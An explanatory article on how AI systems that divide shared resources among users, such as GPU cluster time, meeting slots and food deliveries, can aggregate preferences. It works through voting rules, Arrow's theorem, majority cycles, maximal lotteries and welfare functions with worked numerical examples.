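# Aggregating many users' preferences when an AI system allocates shared resources

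## Users, options and the rule that combines them

Preference aggregation combines several people's preferences into one decision. An AI system has to do this whenever it divides something scarce among the people it serves, such as donated food, meeting slots or time on a shared computer. List's *Social Choice Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes social choice theory as the study of collective decision procedures, which turn individual inputs such as votes or preferences into a collective output. It traces the field to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth century, and credits Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black with its growth in the twentieth. One branch, the theory of fair division, deals with goods that people split among themselves.

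### A cluster and three teams

For example, a company might own a cluster of 90 GPUs, the processors that most AI models train and run on, and let an AI system schedule them. Three teams share the cluster. The Training team wants to train a large model, which works properly only with about 50 GPUs at once. Service runs a product that answers customers' requests around the clock. Experiments has a long queue of short jobs, most of which could wait a day.

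This arrangement is common. Kafonek and Dorsey (2026), in *No Idle GPUs*, describe the same mix at Runway, a maker of video-generation models, where some teams run training jobs for weeks, others serve live requests, and others run short experiments. Scarcity is also common. At the research institute Ai2, about 150 researchers share several thousand GPUs, and Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* puts outstanding requests at two to three times the supply.

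Suppose the company's system must choose tomorrow's schedule from three possible ones. The table shows how many GPUs each team gets under each schedule and how much the schedule is worth to that team, on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures are invented.

| Option | Training | Service | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 GPUs, worth 100 | 10 GPUs, worth 5 | 30 GPUs, worth 90 |
| B | 30 GPUs, worth 25 | 50 GPUs, worth 100 | 10 GPUs, worth 20 |
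| C | 10 GPUs, worth 10 | 30 GPUs, worth 80 | 50 GPUs, worth 100 |

The *users* are the parties whose preferences the system counts, here the three teams. An *option* is a possible outcome. When the outcome is a division of resources, an option is a full statement of who gets what, so "50 GPUs for Training" is only part of an option, while the whole first row is a complete option. The *preference profile* lists all users' preferences over the same options. Here, Training ranks the schedules A, B, C; Service ranks them B, C, A; and Experiments ranks them C, A, B. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns a preference profile into a collective ranking, a choice or an allocation.

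The choice of rule changes which schedule comes first. If the system adds up the values in each row, A comes first with 195, ahead of C with 190 and B with 145. If it looks only at the team that does worst under each schedule, B comes first, because its lowest value is 20, compared with 10 for C and 5 for A. Switching from the first rule to the second raises Service's allocation from 10 GPUs to 50, even though the teams' preferences stay the same.

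Someone also has to decide who counts as a user before any rule can be applied. On the California Institute of Technology's cluster, the unit is the research group. Caltech's *Fairshare & Job Priority* explains that each group's share depends on its number of users and how much it has invested in the cluster. All members of a group draw on one pool of priority, so a researcher's job can move down the queue because colleagues have used the cluster heavily. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), an early call to apply social choice theory to AI, starts with a broader group, the stakeholders, meaning everyone whom a system will affect and whose preferences it would ideally take into account. In the running case, that would include Service's customers, who never submit a job.

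### Ranking, choosing and dividing

Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* distinguishes two kinds of aggregation rule: social welfare functions, which rank all the options, and social choice functions, which pick a single winner. A full ranking is useful to a scheduler when its first choice may become impossible, for example because of a fault, since the system can then move to the next schedule on the list. A single winner is enough for a question such as when to shut the cluster down for maintenance, where the outcome has to be the same for every team.

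Handing out GPUs is different, because each team receives a separate share. Endriss, in *Social Choice Theory as a Foundation for Multiagent Systems*, points out that one could still treat it as a vote in which every possible allocation is an option. But there are 4,186 ways to divide 90 interchangeable GPUs among three teams with none left over, which is too many for any team to rank.

Fair division usually avoids this problem by assuming that each user cares only about their own share. Training then has to say only what 10, 30 or 50 GPUs are worth to it, however the other two teams split the rest. We can also judge the fairness of a split by comparing shares, for instance by asking whether any team would prefer another team's share. The Stanford chapter calls such preferences "private" and preferences about what other people receive "nosy". Nosy preferences can be reasonable. For example,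 if the jobs in Experiments' queue test the live product, that team has a good reason to want Service well supplied, but a list of values for its own GPUs won't include that reason.

### Order, strength and waste

*Ordinal* preferences rank the options, while *cardinal* preferences, or utilities, also measure how much better one option is than another. Training and Experiments each have a first, second and third choice, but an ordinal ballot doesn't show how much each would lose by getting its second choice. In the table, Training's value drops from 100 to 25, because the big run does not fit, while Experiments loses only 10 points.

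Much of the theory discards such information on purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that social scientists should keep to ordinal comparisons because they could not accurately measure utility, and economists in the 1930s went further and wanted to remove cardinal utility from the discipline altogether. The field's most famous result, Arrow's theorem of 1951, also concerns rules that take rankings as input. It shows that no rule for ranking three or more options can satisfy a short list of modest-looking conditions unless one person dictates the outcome.

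A test also named after Pareto needs only ordinal preferences. An option is *Pareto efficient* if no other available option is better for someone and worse for no one. A fourth schedule that gave Training 50 GPUs, Service 10 and Experiments 20, and left 10 idle, would fail the test, because schedule A gives Experiments ten more and takes nothing from the other two. A, B and C all pass, since switching from one to another makes some team worse off. A schedule that gives all 90 GPUs to Training also passes, if Training can use every one of them. The test rules out waste but doesn't determine which efficient schedule to choose.

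Ruling out waste is still worth a lot of money. Kafonek and Dorsey give the example of three teams that have reserved 80, 40 and 32 GPUs but are using 64, 24 and none, which leaves 64 idle. Runway's system lends idle GPUs to a common queue of interruptible jobs and takes them back when their owners need them. The company says that the lending and the reservations together raised the use of its GPUs by more than 20 percentage points. The lending is almost a pure Pareto improvement. It benefits the borrowers and barely harms the owners, who may have to wait 20 to 30 minutes for the borrowers' jobs to shut down before they get their GPUs back.

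### Where the rule sits

Every AI system that allocates resources contains some aggregation rule. The rule's location varies between systems, which affects how easy it is to inspect.

In a conventional scheduler, the rule is written down as an explicit formula. Slurm, a widely used program for running clusters, gives each waiting job a priority number. SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* defines this number as a weighted sum of factors such as waiting time, job size and "fair-share", which compares what a team has used with what the cluster's owners promised it. Most factors run from 0 to 1, and the administrator sets the weights. One of SchedMD's sample configurations gives fair-share a weight of 10,000, and waiting time and size 1,000 each. Suppose Training has already used more than its share (0.2) and has a job that has waited two weeks (1.0) and needs half the machine (0.5). The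 job scores 2,000 + 1,000 + 500 = 3,500. A tiny job that Experiments has just submitted, with a fair-share factor of 0.6, scores about 6,010 and goes ahead of it. Anyone at Training who objects can see exactly why this happened and which weight to dispute.

Few of the factors in that sum are preferences in the theorist's sense. Most describe the job, past use or priorities that administrators have set. Users can adjust their own jobs' priority directly through a "nice" value, but without special privileges they can only lower it. The weights and promised shares do reflect the preferences of whoever sets them. At Ai2, managers divide GPU time among projects in advance, based on their judgment of each project's likely impact, and the scheduler works from those budgets.

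A formula's effects are not always foreseeable, even when the formula is visible. NVIDIA's *Ensuring Balanced GPU Allocation in Kubernetes Clusters with Time-Based Fairshare* describes two teams with equal claims on a pool of 50 spare GPUs, or 25 each. One team continuously submits small jobs, while the other occasionally submits a single large job that needs 40 GPUs from the pool. Because the large job exceeds its team's 25, it waits as long as small jobs keep arriving, possibly forever. NVIDIA, which sells the scheduler, changed the formula to account for past use, by default over the previous week. In its simulation, the large job then runs.

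**Learned preferences.** A system can instead learn from examples what people want. In one design that Conitzer and colleagues propose, developers train a model to predict how a particular person would rate any option, then combine many people's predicted ratings using a rule the developers have chosen openly. For the cluster, the model would predict how each of the three teams would rate a schedule they haven't seen, and the system would combine the three predictions using, for example, a voting rule.

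The more common design has no such separate step. Developers pool everyone's comparisons of outputs and use them to train a *reward model*, which gives each output one score. They then train the AI system to raise that score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when the people comparing outputs disagree, fitting one score to their answers already aggregates their preferences. Under idealised conditions, it produces the same ranking as the Borda rule, a points system from eighteenth-century voting theory. Developers who think of the fitting as statistics have therefore adopted a voting rule, perhaps without deliberately choosing one. The score also depends on who supplies the comparisons, so if Experiments supplied most of them, the score would lean towards what Experiments wants.

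Developers can describe the aims in words and let a language model work out the allocation. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM-Based Reasoning for Multiobjective HPC Job Scheduling*, Jadhav, Deelman and colleagues (2025) had two models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, schedule jobs on a simulated cluster with 256 nodes. At every step, they gave the model a prompt listing the free capacity, the waiting jobs and the earlier decisions. They asked it to balance fairness, which they explained as keeping users' waiting times similar, against finishing all jobs early, keeping the hardware busy and completing many jobs per unit of time, but they gave no weights for these aims. The model wrote out its reasoning and named an action, such as starting a certain job, and a separate program rejected any action that exceeded the cluster's capacity.

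The model therefore set the balance between the aims, and that balance varied from case to case. With large parallel jobs, o4-mini's schedules were fairer than Claude's, but o4-mini did notably badly on fairness with light one-node jobs. The written reasoning makes individual decisions easier to follow, but unlike a formula, it does not let readers work out the next decision.

Language models can accept preferences in ordinary sentences, which is how people tend to state them. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard allocation methods cannot take such input, but also warns that language models operate without the explicit, auditable rules of older decision systems. *Cluster Workload Allocation* (2026) keeps some of both advantages by using a language model only to translate requests. "I want an NVIDIA card" and "this is a CUDA job" (CUDA is NVIDIA's programming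 platform) both become the same machine-readable preference for a GPU. The scheduler still applies the rule, although a bad translation would give it the wrong preferences.

### What most rules take for granted

Voting rules and rules of fair division mostly start from a finished preference profile. Endriss, for example, defines a voting rule as a function of complete and consistent rankings, one for each voter. To treat the wishes of real people as such a profile, a designer has to assume several things about them and about the options:

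- The set of users is known, and everyone agrees on who belongs to it.
- Each user can compare any two options, and the comparisons fit together, so that a team that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Preferences are stable, at least from the moment when users state them until the allocation takes effect.
- Users report what they actually prefer.
- Where a rule uses strength of preference, the strengths are comparable between users, so that a value of 25 for Training stands for as much benefit as a value of 25 for Service.
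- The options are fixed before anyone ranks them, and each is distinct from the others, so that no schedule appears twice under slightly different descriptions.

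## Voting rules, and why majority voting cannot settle who gets what

The simplest way to combine rankings is to take the options two at a time and count how many users prefer each. This is a *majority comparison*, and an option that wins against every other option is a *Condorcet winner*. The *Copeland rule* ranks options by the number of majority comparisons they win. The *Borda rule* ranks them by total points instead. With m options, each user gives m − 1 points to their first choice, m − 2 to their second, and so on down to zero for the last.

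These rules can disagree even in a small case. Suppose the company has grown to five teams, and the system must choose a day to shut down the whole cluster for maintenance. Three teams rank the days Monday, Wednesday, Friday. The other two rank them Wednesday, Friday, Monday. Monday beats each of the other days three to two, so it is the Condorcet winner.

| | Monday | Wednesday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
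| Majority comparisons won (Copeland) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Borda points | 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6 | 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 | 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 |

Copeland puts Monday first and Borda puts Wednesday first. Monday is the first choice of three teams but the last choice of two, while no team ranks Wednesday last. Borda tends to favour broadly acceptable options like Wednesday over ones that a narrower majority prefers. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that this rewards blandness.

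The difference matters for reward models, which ordinarily approximate the Borda ranking. But many developers first replace conflicting answers to a comparison with the majority's answer, and Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces the Copeland ranking instead. If the three days were outputs of an AI system, cleaning the data this way would move first place from Wednesday to Monday.

### A cycle of schedules

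Neither rule helps choose between schedules A, B and C. Training prefers A, then B, then C. Service prefers B, then C, then A, and Experiments prefers C, then A, then B.

| Comparison | Teams for the first | Teams for the second | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | Training, Experiments | Service | A |
| B or C | Training, Service | Experiments | B |
| C or A | Service, Experiments | Training | C |

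This is a *Condorcet cycle*. Every team has a consistent ranking, but one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Whichever schedule the system picks, two of the three teams prefer the same alternative. Each schedule wins one comparison and receives three Borda points, so Copeland and Borda both produce a three-way tie.

If the teams vote on two schedules and then put the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the result. If they start with A against B, A wins but then loses to C, so C is chosen. If they start with B against C, A is chosen, and if they start with A against C, B is chosen.

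### Arrow's theorem

One might hope that a cleverer rule would repair this. Arrow's theorem excludes a very large class of repairs. It concerns rules that take each user's ranking of the options and return one collective ranking, where all the rankings may contain ties but must be complete and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C). If there are at least three options and a finite number of users, two or more, no such rule satisfies all of these conditions:

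- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule returns a collective ranking for every possible preference profile.
- *Weak Pareto.* If every user strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The collective ranking of two options depends only on how users rank those two. If nobody changes their mind about A and B, their collective order stays the same, whatever people now think of C.
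- *Non-dictatorship.* There is no user whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever the others prefer.

Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, outline the standard proof, which relies on *decisive* groups. A group is decisive for A over B if the collective ranking puts A above B whenever everyone in the group prefers A to B, whatever the other users prefer. Weak Pareto makes the group of all users decisive for every pair. The proof then shrinks this group until only one user remains.

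The proof first shows that a group with power over one pair of options has power over every pair. Suppose a group gets its way on A over B even when everyone else prefers B to A. Suppose also that the group ranks the options A, B, C, while everyone else prefers B to both A and C. The collective ranking puts A above B because the group gets its way, and B above C because everyone agrees on that. By transitivity, A is above C. This holds however the others rank A against C, and by independence the collective order of A and C depends only on how people rank those two. The group therefore gets its way on A over C as well. Similar steps extend its power to every pair.

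To finish the proof, suppose Training and Service together form a decisive group, and the three teams rank the schedules in the same cycle as before. Both members prefer B to C, so B is collectively above C. If A is also above C, Training has prevailed on that pair against both other teams. If A is not above C, then B must be above A, and Service has prevailed on that pair against both other teams. By independence, the team that prevailed also does so in every profile where the teams divide the same way over that pair. This power spreads to all pairs, so that team is a dictator. If a decisive group has more members, we can split it and use the same argument to find a smaller decisive group inside it, repeating until one user is left.

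Cycles like Condorcet's can thus arise under rules other than majority voting. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) restates the theorem to say that any rule meeting the four conditions above must, for some profile, return a cycle instead of a ranking. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) instead takes the theorem to describe dictatorship as the only kind of rule that satisfies both Pareto and independence.

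### Which condition to give up

A scheduler often doesn't need a full collective ranking, because it only has to choose one schedule. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, quote an earlier judgment that transitivity of the collective ranking is "probably the least defensible" of Arrow's requirements. But they report that rules which meet only the weaker requirement of avoiding cycles tend to bring back weaker forms of dictatorship or fail in some other serious way.

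The scheduler for one cluster also doesn't have to handle every possible combination of user preferences. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, notes that theorists have worked out which restrictions on preferences guarantee consistent majority decisions, but that many actual situations would easily violate them. Dropping the weak Pareto condition helps even less, because the only additional rules it allows either ignore everyone's preferences or depend on a single user's, according to a 1972 result by Robert Wilson cited in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009).

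Arrow's non-dictatorship condition is essential for choosing a maintenance day, but less clearly so when users receive separate shares and care only about their own. Suppose five colleagues each need one of five meeting slots and choose in turn, a procedure economists call serial dictatorship. The colleague who chooses first is a dictator in Arrow's sense, because her strict preferences always prevail. But she doesn't mind which of the 24 ways the others share out the remaining slots, so their preferences settle that. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (Brandt, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restates the known result that such picking orders produce all the Pareto-efficient assignments and no others. The procedure is harsher with GPUs, because the first team could take all 90.

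Most of the dispute is about independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the Borda rule violates. Suppose the two teams that prefer Wednesday now rank Friday last, behind Monday. Monday's total rises from 6 to 8, Wednesday's stays at 7, and Monday wins, although no team has changed its preference between Monday and Wednesday.

The argument for independence is partly practical. A system that respects it can compare two schedules by asking only about those two, and nobody can reverse their order by adding a third schedule designed to lose. But a third option can carry information. When two teams rank Monday below Friday as well as below Wednesday, this is some evidence that Monday would be really bad for them, and a rule that looks at one pair at a time has to discard it. The evidence is weak because a ranking shows that Friday lies between the other two days but not how far apart they are.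 Adding near-duplicates of Friday would also widen the gap in points between Wednesday and Monday without any change in how the teams feel.

The condition's name also makes it sound milder than it is. It would be odd if the choice among three available schedules depended on how the teams rank a fourth that a power cut has made impossible. Bossert and Weymark (2006), in *Social Choice*, call the requirement that rules this out "independence of infeasible alternatives". Borda satisfies it, provided the system awards points only among available options. But Borda's choice between two options can still change when a third is added or removed. With Friday on the list, Wednesday wins by 7 points to 6. With Friday removed, Monday wins by 3 points to 2. Rejecting that outcome too requires a stronger argument than the irrelevance of impossible options.

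A rule can also violate independence only in cycles. Split Cycle, the voting rule in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020), follows majority comparisons wherever there is no cycle. Inside a cycle, a victory counts only if its margin is larger than the smallest margin in that cycle. For example, if A beats B by five votes, B beats C by three and C beats A by one, then C's victory does not count and A wins. Without the cycle, C's one-vote lead would have been enough to defeat A, so whether C defeats A depends on how users rank B. In the scheduling case, all three margins are one vote, so no victory counts and the result is again a tie.

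### Ten units and three teams

Cycles are unavoidable when people divide something that each of them wants more of. Suppose the three teams divide 10 units of computing time, and each cares only about its own share. If we list the shares in the order (Training, Service, Experiments), the division (5, 5, 0) loses to (6, 0, 4), because Training and Experiments both gain. That division loses to (0, 3, 7), which is better for Service and Experiments. And (0, 3, 7) loses to (5, 5, 0), which is better for Training and Service.

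This can happen to any division of the 10 units. At least one team always has four or more, and the other two can vote to share those units between themselves. Even (4, 3, 3), the most equal split possible in whole units, loses to (0, 5, 5). Sen's example of a case where majority rule tends to be "thoroughly inconsistent" is the division of a cake among people who care only about their own slices.

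Whoever controls the proposals can exploit the inconsistency. Starting from (4, 3, 3), Training could propose (5, 5, 0), then (6, 0, 4), (7, 3, 0), (8, 0, 2) and finally (9, 1, 0). Two of the three teams gain at every step, so if the teams judge each proposal by its immediate effect, Training gets nine of the ten units after five votes. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) proves that problems of distribution are open to agenda manipulation under every voting rule that gives nobody a veto, so changing the required majority does not solve the problem unless it gives someone a veto.

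Vetoes bring stability, but according to *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019), when players divide a dollar once and some of them have a veto, those players take the whole dollar. Repetition can help, because users who divide a resource every day can base today's vote on what happened before. The paper cites work by Bernheim and Slavov showing that, under majority rule, a stable plan for repeated divisions can exist even though no single division is a Condorcet winner.

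Majority voting also works poorly when each user receives exactly one item. Brandt and colleagues study the assignment of n objects to n people, such as offices to employees, and note that majority cycles are even more frequent here than in ordinary voting. They prove that with five or more people, a sequence of majority votes (counting ties as acceptable steps) can lead from any assignment to almost any other, unless nearly everyone has a different favourite. For the five colleagues and their meeting slots, at least 118 of the 120 possible assignments would be reachable. In one example with seven people, the votes can lead to an assignment that gives many of them their last choice.

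Majority comparisons can still narrow the options. Brandt and colleagues also looked at the assignments that beat every other assignment by majority, either directly or through one intermediate assignment (in which case one of the two comparisons may be a tie). They checked all the roughly nine million essentially different preference profiles for five people, and the most common result was a shortlist of two assignments.

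The usual way to avoid cycles is to vote on a question where preferences are *single-peaked*. Suppose the teams vote on what percentage of the cluster to hold back for urgent jobs, and each team has an ideal figure and likes other figures less the further they lie from it on either side. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, majority comparisons produce a consistent ranking, with the median ideal at the top. If the ideals are 5, 10 and 40 per cent, 10 wins because the teams at 5 and 10 prefer it to anything higher, and the teams at 10 and 40 prefer it to anything lower.

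Divisions among three teams do not fit on a line like this. When three options lie on a line and preferences are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle option last. But in the division cycle, Training ranks (0, 3, 7) last, Service ranks (6, 0, 4) last and Experiments ranks (5, 5, 0) last, so none of them can go in the middle. With two teams, a division is a single number and preferences over it are single-peaked, but the teams want opposite ends of the line, so every vote is a tie.

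Users can sometimes arrange their options along a single line by voting on a rule for dividing the resource instead of on the division itself. *Redistribution with Needs* (2024) considers people who differ in income and needs and vote within a family of redistribution rules. It finds that each of three such families always contains a majority winner. On the cluster, the teams could vote on one setting of the scheduler, such as the weight it gives to past use. If each team had a preferred weight and liked other weights less the further they were from it in either direction, the median preferred weight would win. This works because it rules out most divisions before anyone votes, so a lot depends on who chose the setting.

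### Arrow's theorem when users care only about their own share

Majority cycles alone do not show that Arrow's theorem applies to dividing resources. If every team always wants more of a single resource, each team must rank the divisions by the size of its own share, so only one preference profile is possible. A rule can then meet all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain, for example by ranking divisions by their smallest share and breaking ties by the next smallest. Such a rule satisfies independence automatically because preferences never change.

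The difficulty returns with two or more resources, such as GPUs and memory, because teams can then differ in how much of one they would give up for the other. Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite took the main step towards such cases in 1979, when they showed that Arrow's conclusion does not need every possible profile. It holds if users can rank certain sets of three options in any order and these sets overlap. By Arrow's theorem, each such set has a dictator. Two sets that share a pair of options must have the same dictator, because two people cannot both dictate the ranking of that pair. A chain of overlapping sets therefore has one dictator for all its options.

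Their theorem does not cover selfish users, as Le Breton and Weymark explain, because it assumes that everyone has the same set of possible preferences over the options. A selfish Training team ranks divisions of the resources by what Training gets, which the Service team would never do. Later results by Border and by Bordes and Le Breton do cover selfish users. They show that weak Pareto and independence again imply a dictator if there are at least two divisible resources, every user always receives something, and users may have any of the preferences that economists normally assume.

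The impossibility has an exception when some users may receive nothing. For two users, Le Breton and Weymark describe a rule that satisfies all three remaining conditions, but one user still dictates the ranking of all allocations in which both receive something. The other gets their way only when the comparison involves an allocation that leaves somebody with nothing, so this is more a technical exception than a usable rule. When the items are indivisible and each person receives one, the impossibility holds for four or more people.

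According to Sen, one reason such rules do badly at distribution is that Arrow's conditions together make them depend only on who votes for and against each option, not on what the option contains. They cannot favour an allocation for being more equal, or take account of whether one user's loss is greater than another's gain. Sen shows that allowing such comparisons of gains and losses would be enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result.

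Asking for less than a full ranking also helps. Bossert and Weymark report that the choice version of Arrow's conditions can be satisfied if the system only ever has to choose from complete sets of feasible allocations of divisible goods. One procedure that satisfies them gives every user an equal share of each resource and lets them trade at market prices. It succeeds partly because one of the conditions, consistency between choices from a list of options and choices from a shorter version of it, never applies.

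### Drawing lots

When majority preferences form a cycle, every schedule loses a majority vote to some other schedule, but a lottery over schedules can be unbeaten on average. A *maximal lottery* gives each schedule a probability such that no other schedule or lottery beats it on average. The quantity averaged is the majority margin, which is the number of users who prefer the first option minus the number who prefer the second.

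In the scheduling cycle, let a, b and c be the probabilities that the lottery draws schedules A, B and C. Every margin is one vote. Against A, the lottery wins by one vote when it draws C and loses by one vote when it draws B, so its expected margin is c − b. Against B the expected margin is a − c, and against C it is b − a. None of these may be negative, so c ≥ b, b ≥ a and a ≥ c. Only equal probabilities satisfy all three, so the system should draw each schedule with probability one third.

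When the margins in a three-way cycle are unequal, a maximal lottery gives the options unequal probabilities. In an example from Brandl and Brandt, 100 delegates compare four budget proposals. The first proposal beats the second by 40 votes, the second beats the third by 10, and the third beats the first by 10. The maximal lottery gives the third a probability of two thirds, the first and second one sixth each, and the fourth zero. In a cycle like this, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

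Such a lottery always exists. Brandl and Brandt also prove that the majority margins behind it yield the only collective preference that treats users alike and satisfies both Pareto and independence. Their result drops transitivity and requires each user to prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better option, regardless of how much better it is. For example, this rule makes Training indifferent between schedule B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, although A is worth 100 to Training, B only 25 and C 10.

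The proportions can be shares of money or time instead of probabilities. Averaging the three cluster schedules would give each team 30 GPUs. Training would be worse off, because 30 GPUs are worth only 25 to it and the lottery has an expected value of (100 + 25 + 10) / 3 = 45. The other two teams would prefer the even split, which is worth 80 to Service and 90 to Experiments, compared with about 62 and 70 for the lottery. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that their assumptions exclude resources whose value rises unevenly with the amount.

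Lotteries therefore seem most acceptable when splitting would destroy what people want, as with a meeting slot, and when their claims are equally good. They are harder to defend when a useful even split exists. If three selfish users divide something perfectly divisible, there is a maximal lottery in which each user's share is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and two thirds of the total. Everyone has the same prospects, but the results will usually be unequal. Such a lottery would be hard to justify to three households sharing enough donated food for all of them.

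The effects of drawing lots also depend on how often the system draws and what a loser suffers. With a new draw every morning, the teams' luck would roughly even out over a few months. But each time the system drew schedule A, Service would have only 10 GPUs, worth 5 to it, and its customers might lose the product for a day, which good luck later in the month would not undo. The company could first exclude schedules that leave any team below an agreed minimum. If this removed only A, the cycle would disappear too, and B would beat C by two votes to one. The minimum would then largely decide the outcome, so the teams would have good reason to argue about its level.

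### Matters that are one user's own

Weak Pareto, which seems the safest of Arrow's conditions, can conflict with letting people decide their own affairs. Amartya Sen proved this result, known as the liberal paradox, in 1970. Suppose at least two users each have a personal matter, meaning a pair of options on which the collective preference must match that user's own. No rule can meet this requirement for every profile, satisfy weak Pareto and always avoid cycles.

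For example, suppose an AI system could arrange meetings better by reading the private notes in one person's calendar. It can read Ana's notes, Ben's notes or neither. Each person should decide whether the system reads their own notes.

Ana distrusts the feature and would most like the system to read neither set of notes. If it must read one, she would rather it read hers, because she thinks Ben is careless about privacy and will regret it. Ben likes the feature and would most like the system to read Ana's notes, because he thinks she would benefit most. He ranks reading his own notes second and "neither" last. Ana's right puts "neither" above "Ana's notes", and Ben's right puts "Ben's notes" above "neither". Both prefer "Ana's notes" to "Ben's notes", so weak Pareto puts the first above the second, which completes a cycle.

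The conflict comes from nosy preferences, which are preferences about other people's affairs. If Ana cared only about her own notes and Ben only about his, the system could read Ben's, leave Ana's alone and satisfy both. Selfish preferences would therefore remove this conflict, even though they make the division of resources unstable.

One response is to limit weak Pareto, so that agreement doesn't count when it rests on people's wishes about someone else's private business. A designer can do this by making access to the notes a setting that each person controls and keeping it out of the preference profile. Another response is to let people trade their rights. If each exercised their own, the system would read Ben's notes, though both would prefer that it read Ana's instead. Ana could offer to open her notes on condition that Ben keeps his closed. But they would have to make that bargain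 themselves, because if the system inferred Ana's consent from her ranking, it would be making a decision that the right was meant to leave to her.

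## How strongly people care, and whether it can be compared

If a system knows how much each user values each option, on a scale that means the same for everyone, it can meet all of Arrow's conditions by adding up the values. Majority preferences among the three cluster schedules form a cycle, but totals can always be ranked. No single team dictates the ranking, and a schedule that every team values more gets a higher total. The ranking of any two schedules depends only on how much the teams value those two, which is the natural form of Arrow's independence condition when the input is numerical.

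The system needs numbers that it can compare between users. Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's conclusion still holds if every user has a cardinal utility but those utilities can't be compared between users, as Blackorby and Bossert (2004) recount in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. Training values schedules A and B at 100 and 25. If those numbers have meaning only on Training's own scale, we can pick a new zero and a new unit, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Subtracting 25 and dividing by 75 turns 100 and 25 into 1 and 0. A similar conversion turns any pair of values with A ahead into 1 and 0, whatever the gap. So if the system compares two schedules using only the teams' values for those two, as independence requires, it can tell only which one each team prefers. Rankings give it the same information, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

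### The sum, the product and the minimum

A system that can compare users' utilities still has to decide how to combine them. *Utilitarian welfare* is the sum of the utilities, *Nash welfare* is their product, and *maximin* uses only the lowest. Suppose a food bank's AI system can divide a delivery among three pantries in three ways. Each pantry reports how many hundreds of meals it could serve under each division, and the system treats these figures as utilities.

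| Division | Pantries' values | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12, 2, 2 | 16 | 48 | 2 |
| Y | 7, 3, 4 | 14 | 84 | 3 |
| Z | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 64 | 4 |

The sum is highest for X, the product for Y and the minimum for Z. X has a higher sum than Z because the first pantry gains 8 and the other two lose only 4 between them. The product depends on proportional changes. Moving from Z to Y raises the first pantry's value by 75 per cent and lowers the second's by 25 per cent, and since 1.75 × 0.75 is more than 1, the product rises. The minimum depends only on the worst-off, so it is the same for (4, 4, 4) and (4, 9, 9). A refinement called *leximin* breaks such ties by comparing the next-lowest values.

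For the cluster, schedule A has the highest sum and B has the highest minimum, but C has the highest product. C's product is 10 × 80 × 100 = 80,000, compared with 50,000 for B and 45,000 for A.

Now suppose the first pantry starts counting family dinners for four instead of single meals. Its numbers fall to a quarter of what they were, although the food is the same.

| Division | Pantries' values | Sum | Product | Minimum |
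|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3, 2, 2 | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| Y | 1.75, 3, 4 | 8.75 | 21 | 1.75 |
| Z | 1, 4, 4 | 9 | 16 | 1 |

The sum now picks Z and the minimum picks X, reversing their earlier choices. The product still picks Y, because every product has fallen to a quarter of its earlier value. A food bank could notice the problem and convert dinners back into meals. But when users rate how much an outcome matters to them, nobody knows how many of one user's points equal one of another's.

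Letting a language model choose the rule may not settle the question either. *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation* (Becquey, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models, including GPT-4.1, on a family of rules with a single setting, p. At p = 1 a rule minimises the average loss, and as p grows it moves towards minimising the largest loss. The researchers repeatedly asked each model to choose between two outcomes, for example in disaster relief, and used the answers to narrow down its p. The rule a model seemed to hold depended heavily on where the search started. All four models came out as roughly utilitarian when it started at p = 1, but they tended to come out as more egalitarian when it started at the other extreme.

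### What each rule has to compare

Sen first asks what the numbers are supposed to mean. For each possible meaning, he lists the changes to the numbers that preserve it and accepts only rules that produce the same ranking under all those changes. The table shows the results of this test for the rules above.

| What the numbers are supposed to show | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Rule that passes |
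|---|---|---|
| Only each user's own order | Any order-preserving change, made separately for each user | Dictatorship |
| Each user's gains and losses, on a private scale | A new zero and a new unit for each user | Dictatorship |
| Gains and losses that are comparable between users | A new zero for each user, one new unit for all | Sum |
| Who is better off than whom | The same order-preserving change for all users | Minimum |
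| Each user's proportional gains and losses from a fixed zero | A new unit for each user | Product |

Using the sum requires a common unit across users, but not knowing who is better off in absolute terms. Using the minimum does require knowing that, for example whether Service with 10 GPUs is worse off than Training with 10, but it doesn't require a common unit. The product requires neither, which makes it attractive when users report on their own scales.

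The product does need a zero point for each user. In the original figures, suppose the first pantry already has food in stock for 1,000 meals and includes it in every number. Its values become 22, 17 and 14, and the products become 88 for X, 204 for Y and 224 for Z, so Z wins instead of Y. X still has the highest sum, since all three totals rise by 10. A designer who uses the product therefore has to decide whether existing stock counts. For GPUs, "what the team could do with none" is a plausible zero, but it is hard to say what zero would be for the day of a maintenance shutdown. All values must also be positive, because a single zero makes the whole product zero however much everyone else benefits, and two negative values multiply to a positive one.

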